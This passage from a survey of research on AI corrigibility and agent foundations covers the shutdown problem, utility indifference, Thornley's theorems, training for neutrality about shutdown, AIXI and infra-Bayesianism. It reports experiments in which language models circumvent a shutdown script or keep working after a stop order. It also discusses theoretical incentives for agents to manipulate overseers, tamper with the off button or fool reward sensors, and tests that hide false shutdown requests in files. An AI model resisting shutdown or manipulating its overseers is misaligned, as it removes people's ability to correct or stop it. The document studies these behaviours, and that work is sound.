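Raising the reward for shutdown creates the opposite problem. If the reward is 20, the agent expects 14 from leaving the button alone and 20 from pressing it. If it cannot reach the button, it may do something alarming enough to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues proved that when such manipulative actions are available, the agent does better by preventing the press if the reward for shutdown is low enough, and by causing it if the reward is high enough.

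In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) make deliberate use of the incentive to cause shutdown. Their AI's goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work as a means to that end. If it escapes human control, it switches itself off. They argue that its incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is not very serious, but that depends on whether working is an easier way to get switched off than making threats.

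Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent with the wrong goal would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also didn't think uncertainty about the goal was enough. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

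### Paying the agent for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns on humanity. An AI that cares about the explosion will try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

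f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example, the agent now expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Disabling the button would lower this to 9, and pressing it would gain the agent nothing, so it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

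Someone certain that there will never be a fire does not replace the battery in the smoke alarm. If the button breaks and repairing it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, the agent gets 9.9 by repairing it and 10 by leaving it broken.

Successors raise the same difficulty. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would reduce the value of the project from 10 to 9.9. Without that feature, a shutdown would cause an accident with a U_S value of −1,000. The correction term then rises to 1,010, which cancels the effect of the accident, so the agent still expects 10 and leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain and however large the harm.

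The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of the unpressed case is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. Similarly, if it knew that people would shut it down on hearing what it considers good news, it would have a reason to change how they react.

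Indifference therefore meets the first requirement and removes the most obvious incentives to tamper with the button. However, it does not make the agent protect the button or pass the shutdown behaviour on to its successors, and managing the news restores some incentives to tamper. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might stop the agent from managing the news. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with successors, because it is caused by the same compensation that makes indifference work.

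Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that satisfy all five requirements and a sixth that Holtman adds. It also describes a case where an agent that provably satisfies all six is still less corrigible than its designers would like, so the list may be incomplete.

### Thornley's three theorems

The proofs by Soares and colleagues cover agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about a wider class of agents and stated every premise explicitly. An agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone has to violate at least one of these premises, so each premise suggests a possible solution, which is to build an agent that violates it.

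In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The premises concern its preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

- *Option set independence.* Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- *Backward induction.* It predicts what it would do next and uses the prediction to judge its options now.
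- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation.* It cares about what happens, and not about whether it tampered with the button along the way.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.* Moving probability between two lotteries it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
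- *Better chances.* It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A rather than B.

Under these premises, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it.

That would be harmless if the agent had no preference about when it shuts down. The second theorem makes this unlikely. It keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. If two lotteries are equal, anything better than one is also better than the other. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and for a given lifespan it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with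 a long one, and the agent can consider at most 6 of those pairs equal. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and so may have a reason to tamper.

The third theorem shows that making an agent give up something it values in order to tamper does not dependably prevent tampering. Suppose an agent would rather discover 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow than 5 on each day, and would rather discover 5 on each day than discover 5 today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent needs some patience to be useful.

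The natural premise to challenge is that the agent is indifferent to tampering. Thornley doubts that training could make an agent dislike tampering strongly and generally enough, because tampering is a complicated concept and developers are bad at predicting what AI systems will do.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems do not account for the effect of asking an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request also gives the agent evidence, since people who urgently want it to stop may have noticed that it is about to cause a disaster. Thorstad grants that agents will not always do what people want, but he thinks this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

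The objection weakens the inference from the proofs to existential risk, which is Thorstad's main target, but it does not refute the proofs themselves. It is less convincing as reassurance. If an agent stops because it treats a request as good evidence, it is in the same position as the agent in the off-switch game, and will carry on if it trusts its own judgement more than the person's. If it simply respects requests, it needs the disposition that Thornley doubts anyone can reliably train.

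### Agents with no preference about their lifespan

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. Someone may have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and still have none when the seaside hotel cuts its price by £5. They cannot consider the two holidays exactly equal, because then the discount would make them prefer the seaside. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

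Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until shutdown. Given a choice of lengths, such an agent picks one at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Thornley proved that POST, with some further conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

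Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run, in which it would score 10, and a long run, in which it would score 100. It can interfere to raise the chance of the long run to 90%, but the effort would reduce its scores to 9 and 90. Interfering raises its expected score from 55 to 81.9, so an ordinary maximiser interferes. A neutral agent does not, because interfering would lower its score whether the run was short or long.

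To train agents this way, Thornley and his colleagues repeat the same task many times and pay less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in rounds 1 and 2 has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again in round 3, and by 1.11 if it switches to the short one. Its best policy is to vary the length and collect as much as possible each time.

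In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues first tried this on very simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves from square to square. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues used neural networks, which collected coins in mazes that each contained a button to delay shutdown. On new mazes, agents trained to be neutral with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing between two lengths of time before shutdown with equal probability. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored close to 0. The neutral agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available in the time they had chosen than the ordinary agents did, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training mazes.

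Cullen and colleagues then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long one. Before training, Qwen gave the longer runs a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. After training, the probabilities on new tasks were 0.487 for Qwen and 0.502 for Llama, and both models almost always avoided the bad options.

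The more informative test used a kind of prompt the models had not trained on. In these prompts, they could accept a lower score for each length in exchange for a higher chance of a later shutdown. As in the example above, this trade raised the expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
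| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A fully neutral agent would never give up score to influence shutdown, so the training had only partly carried over. Llama had also learned something cruder than neutrality, since it avoided influencing shutdown even when influencing it would have improved its score for both lengths. Choosing a labelled option in a written test is also very different from resisting shutdown with real tools.

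Thorstad mainly objects that neutral agents perform worse. In one of his mazes, the game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure usefulness only against what is possible in the game length the agent chose. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but no experiment has yet tested this. The loss of performance would be greatest in long jobs where the agent has to keep itself running, for example by renewing the lease on its server.

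Successors are a weak point here too. In a reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its authors granted that POST does not guarantee that the agent's sub-agents will accept shutdown. He expected the risk to be manageable, because exact copies would also be neutral, making capable copies that were not neutral would require a training process, and a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing. These reasons apply better to copies than to ordinary software, since a script that restarts a stopped job is easy to write and has no preferences.

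POST is meant to be a failsafe for agents whose other goals have gone wrong, so it helps only if it is easier to instil than good goals are. Cullen and colleagues think it is, because anyone can see how long an agent ran and reward it accordingly. A later section takes up the deeper doubt about whether a capable agent can keep incomplete preferences at all.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps complete preferences and changes what the agent maximises. It receives five separate scores, in order of priority:

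1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *The task*: a payoff between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety. If B is 10, for example, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without approval then loses 2 × 43 = 86 on deference and can gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 from lying, impact and the task together.

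Nayebi proved that in a single round of an off-switch game, every best policy for this agent waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible, and only then pursues the task. This holds even if the person is badly informed or makes mistakes, because the reward for waiting does not depend on how good the person's decision is. However, the agent also waits when it should not. In the file-deletion example from the previous section, the person does worse with a machine that always waits than under the best plan.

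Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since a machine can wait for approval from a person who approves harmful actions. His guarantee that the person is not made worse off on average assumes that the person rejects any action they should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, in which the agent learns the scores from data, plans imperfectly and may create sub-agents that inherit the same scores. The probability of a violation stays below a bound proportional to the errors in learning and planning. But the theorem applies to very few agents, because it requires a discount factor γ below 1/9. Every safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. One of those margins is never larger than the fourth weight, and M is always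 more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. An agent that meets this condition values a reward two steps away at less than 1.3% of an immediate one, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors above 0.9. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for patient agents, but that also raises M, so γ must still be below 1/9.

The bound also loosens quickly as rounds are added. With a discount factor of 0.05, it multiplies the errors by 168,421 after five rounds. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It requires the agent's expected task payoff always to equal B, the highest possible, and even then it allows no error.

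The old objection to penalties also applies here. Nayebi assumes that the learned scores are nearly right for every possible history, but developers can test a trained network only on a sample. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans may find the histories where its truthfulness score is wrong. Nayebi answers that the ranking removes the conflict between safety and the task, leaving the ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering enough good data. That description is fair, but gathering that data may be most of the problem.

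Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every finished agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing until P finishes and then violates corrigibility. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also tell whether P ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in general.

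The result rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove things about a particular agent if it is designed to make such proofs possible. Nayebi is more concerned with agents that an attacker has altered, whose design nobody controls. He proposes checking a fixed number of these agents' steps, and proves that this can be done efficiently and without revealing an agent's code to the inspector. An agent that passes may still misbehave after those steps.

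### Do language models resist shutdown?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would run a script to shut them down. As Thorstad recounts, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 almost did, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

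Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when even clearer instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems. The models also stopped resisting when they learned that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Confusion about which instruction took priority explains these results better.

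*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test in October 2026. Shutdown requests were inserted into recordings of programming work, and seven models were asked to continue from there. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on a set of software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

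In a smaller set of trials, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The correct response to these requests was to continue the task. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, with check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
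|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who is asking, a model that stops readily for its operator also tends to stop for an impostor. Much of what looks like resistance in the third column may therefore be reasonable suspicion. Suspicion was also the most common reason models gave for not stopping on these tasks when they had the check, though few of the models that gave this reason used it.

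Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these were slips, in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others it tried to finish the job. After a budget warning that included an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

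These trials measure only whether a model stops when asked. A model that had talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues point out. The models were also pursuing tasks that someone had just given them. The shutdown problem was meant to address agents with a mistaken goal left over from training, and such an agent might behave quite differently.

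## What kind of probability suits an agent smaller than its world?

The machines in the last two sections start with probabilities, which evidence can correct only if they do not rule out the truth. An obvious precaution is to rule out as little as possible. AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section, takes this about as far as it can go, but it has serious weaknesses. These have led researchers to study both agents that work with incomplete descriptions of the world and systems that predict without acting.

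### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next symbol of any sequence. Imagine feeding random coin flips to a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A program that is ℓ bits long comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits make a program 1,024 times less likely. The probability that the output begins with the sequence x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

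Suppose a sequence starts with a hundred 1s. A 10-bit program prints 1s forever, and a 20-bit program prints a hundred 1s and then a 0. Both fit the data, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the shorter program. If they were the only candidates, the next symbol would be a 1 with probability 1,024/1,025. If a 0 came instead, the shorter program would be ruled out.

If some program generates the sequence, this method makes a limited number of mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the limit as a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. That length depends on the choice of universal computer. But a translator of fixed length can turn programs for one computer into programs for another, so changing the computer adds at most a constant number of mistakes.

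### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI uses an interactive version of this prior to choose actions. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If m is the last step of its life, then at step t it chooses

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × Σ_{p: U(p, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

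- p is a program that stands for a possible world, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is its weight.
- U(p, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m picks out the programs that turn this series of actions into this series of percepts. Any program that got the past wrong drops out of the sum.
- r_t + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over e averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max over a assumes that the agent will also choose well later.
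- The argmax at the front is the action with the highest score.

Suppose one step remains and two programs are still consistent with what AIXI has observed. The 5-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The 7-bit program gives 0 for going left and 1 for going right. Going left scores 1/32, or 0.031, and going right scores 1/128, or 0.008, so AIXI goes left. If the 7-bit program gave a reward of 5 for going right, that action would score 5/128, or 0.039, and AIXI would go right.

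Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions and that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI. It lets people ask what an agent would do if only its goal and its evidence limited it. It also underlies Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

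### What AIXI leaves out

Nobody can compute AIXI's choices. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that fit the data so far. This total approaches the true value from below, but the computer can never determine how close it is. Choosing the best action exactly may be even harder.

This also affects which worlds AIXI can consider. Its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and AIXI itself does not meet that condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's hypotheses, even though the first one's prior seemed to leave nothing out.

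The third weakness appears even when the true world is among the hypotheses. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish, as long as it expects that policy to earn something. Suppose the policy is to sit still, which earns 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Their construction has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary universal prior and call it ξ.
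2. Define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent sits still. The first time it moves, ν pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Form a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Let ε be 0.1, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.05.

The new prior still gives every computable environment some probability. But ν has 10/11 of the total weight, so moving can earn at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on average. Sitting still earns 0.2, so AIXI sits still. While it does, ν and ξ predict the same things, so no observation changes their weights and AIXI never finds out whether moving would have been better.

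An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a bad guess about the actions it avoids. Someone who only predicts sequences doesn't have this problem, because the next symbol always arrives and corrects a bad guess. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of computer in a way that Solomonoff's predictions do not. By changing the computer, they can push AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure close to the minimum and the score of any computable policy close to the maximum. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal gives little reason to prefer it.

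The objection that such priors are contrived is fair for another of Leike and Hutter's examples, in which every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all the scramblings, no action is better than any other. The example requires a computer on which no program is shorter than m bits, a choice Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural universal computer. Making the agent explore, or making it optimistic about what it has not tried, would release it from the policy of sitting still, which helps if hell is imaginary but does great harm if it is real.

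### Rewards and endings

AIXI maximises a reward signal rather than whatever the signal was meant to measure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose. They allow any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and percepts in place of the reward, and prove that a best policy still exists.

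This forced them to decide what some of AIXI's hypotheses mean. Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability could be read as the chance that the agent dies. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. If the reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t), always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

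The other reading is that the program has stopped making predictions, and the missing probability represents ignorance. It could belong to any continuation, so the agent has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability. The agent can then judge each policy by the distribution under which it does worst.

When rewards are never negative, the two readings give the same answer, because the worst continuation gives zero reward, as death does. They differ when every reward is negative. If death counts as zero, the agent prefers to die, as earlier researchers had noticed. Under the ignorance reading, it gains nothing by ending its history, since it assumes the worst about whatever follows. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and the ignorance reading is somewhat easier to compute.

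The new utility function still applies to the agent's actions and perceptions. Someone who wants a clean river has to express that as a preference about sensor readings, and a photograph of a clean river placed in front of the sensor would satisfy that preference.

### Repairs that keep the universal prior

The obvious way to put AIXI inside its world, mentioned in the first section, is to predict actions and percepts together by the same rules. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the first detailed analysis of this approach. In this version, a program gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the environment badly. The paper tests it on perhaps the simplest environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept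 will match its action.

Those sequences are uncomputable and chosen to cause trouble, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. A partial fix is to rescale the agent's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The agent then eventually learns any environment without randomness, but whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open problem. The paper favors an older fix, in which a reflective oracle lets the agent's hypotheses include agents like itself. Reflective oracles appear again in the section on how agents reason about one another.

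AIXI plans with a model of its environment, while most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that it learns directly how much reward to expect from each action. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, takes the model-free approach, using a weighted mixture of hypotheses about its own future reward. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random. The total reward over the next H steps is not known until those steps are over, so AIQI can't use the most recent totals as data. It therefore records a total only once every N steps, where N is at least H.

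Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value, in every environment covered by their assumptions. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this for margins below 1/4. AIQI's random actions would also keep it from sitting still. However, the best possible value is measured from the agent's current position. An agent whose early mistake led to an irreversible disaster would count as optimal from then on, because it could no longer do any better.

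AIQI also needs a "grain of truth", meaning that its hypotheses must include the true distribution of its future rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Reflective oracles provide a way to meet this requirement, but an ordinary computer cannot implement them exactly.

### Why Bayesian guarantees need the truth

A grain of truth is a form of realizability. Proofs about Bayesian learners rely on it because of a simple inequality. If the true world has a prior weight of w, then the agent's overall probability for any sequence of events is at least w times the sequence's true probability. If w is 2^(−20), the agent's predictions can be worse than perfect ones by at most 20 bits in total over its whole life. If w is zero, the inequality puts no limit on this loss.

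Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In a long enough run, heads will at some point be 20 ahead, and the agent will then favour 0.6 by more than 3,000 to 1. Later, tails will be 20 ahead, and it will favour 0.4 just as strongly. While the agent believes in 0.6, it expects to gain 0.5 from a bet on heads that costs 5.5 and pays 10, but it loses 0.5 on average, however much data it has seen.

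Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the world and compare the learner with the best strategy in some class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why this approach has worked poorly beyond simple prediction. In reinforcement learning, it usually requires an impossible amount of data. Even in bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly chooses among a set of options, it fails when the class of strategies is infinite.

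### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts that Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). In this theory, a hypothesis does not have to describe the world completely. It can be a set Ψ of probability distributions, which says that the truth lies somewhere in the set and nothing about where. The value of a payoff f is its expectation under the least favourable member:

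E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent then takes the action for which this minimum is highest. Suppose a bet costs 4 and pays 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. In the worst case the bet is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so the agent declines. Someone who used the middle of the range, 0.45, would expect to gain 0.5 and accept. The infra-Bayesian agent also refuses the other side of the bet, where it would receive 4 and might have to pay 10, because the worst case there is 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. A Bayesian always finds at least one side of such a bet acceptable.

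Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice are much older than infra-Bayesianism, but Kosoy and Appel added a theory of how an agent with such beliefs can learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe quite well how its arm moves and how objects respond. The people in the house are less predictable and may react to what the robot did earlier, so the robot's hypothesis specifies only a range of probabilities for what they do. The robot can hold many such hypotheses, and for its learning to work, the world has to satisfy only one of them, which is a much weaker condition than matching a complete description.

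Learning also requires a way to update, and the natural method has a flaw. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent wins a prize. Otherwise, the agent has to bet on red or black for the same prize. Planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of the prize, because any of the 60 black or yellow balls will win it. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

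The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. It therefore switches to red, against its own plan.

Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by keeping the value of the branch that did not happen. It turns each distribution into a pair, made up of the remaining probabilities and a constant for that value. If there are k black balls, betting on black is worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is 2/3 whatever k is. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent sticks to black. When the set has only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

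### Regret bounds

To measure learning, Appel and Kosoy imagine T rounds against an adversary. One hypothesis in the agent's class is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round it chooses an action, and the adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. If V* is the best payoff that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in one round, the regret is

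R_T = T × V* − the agent's expected total reward

This is a weaker standard than matching the best action in hindsight, which is impossible with reasonable resources in some problems of this kind.

Kosoy had shown earlier that for a broad class of problems with a linear structure, regret need grow only as fast as √T. If the constants were 1, regret would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Appel and Kosoy improved the constants and identified which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. For repeated episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they obtained a bound of roughly H√(S³AT). They did not provide a fast algorithm for achieving any of these bounds.

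Kosoy and Pathak supplied one for a special case in October 2026. In their problem, the actions form a ball, as do the outcomes, and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome of each action. Their learner keeps a region of outcomes it treats as possible and picks the action with the best worst case inside it. The region starts small, so the learner begins optimistic. It repeats the action until the average outcome strays too far from the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T.

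Their first version repeated every action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to about √T, which no algorithm can beat by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The special case is narrow. Kosoy and Pathak proved that the problem becomes NP-hard, which makes a fast algorithm very unlikely, if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the set of all ways to divide a whole into a fixed number of shares. The possible probabilities for a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so this is an ordinary change. Slightly richer constraints also make the problem NP-hard. In another example, learning stays hard even though finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy.

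### The price of caution

An agent that always considers the worst case may turn down good opportunities. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first such agent that learns, and measured how much reward it lost by being cautious. The agent chose repeatedly between two arms, the first giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the first arm sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to either kind of world, while the Bayesian agents started with definite probabilities.

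| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly safe worlds, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent stayed cautious throughout and chose that arm about 99 times. But the Bayesian failed only because its prior was extreme. The figures imply that in a risky world the trapped arm loses about 9.6 per pull compared with the other one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm gives more reward will avoid the trapped arm unless it thinks the chance of a risky world is below about 4%. With an ordinary prior of one half, it would have avoided that arm.

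Appel and Kosoy partly answer the charge of excessive caution. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more precise than others. An agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose that in the earlier bet the agent also has the hypothesis that the chance of winning is between 0.5 and 0.6, and that this hypothesis is true. Accepting the bet then guarantees an average gain of 1. An agent with low regret on that hypothesis must eventually earn about that much, even if nature is not adversarial.

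The answer depends on whether the agent has precise hypotheses and can test them without losing much. A vague hypothesis is true of many possible worlds, but for the same reason it guarantees the agent little, and a useful one may need almost as much detail as a Bayesian hypothesis. Testing is also difficult if the agent can lose 1,000 by trying an arm. The agent is then in much the same position as AIXI when AIXI refuses to move, although the agent's fear may be justified.

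### Predictors without goals

Part of the trouble comes from asking one system both to learn about the world and to act in it. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", whose core only predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal safety argument.

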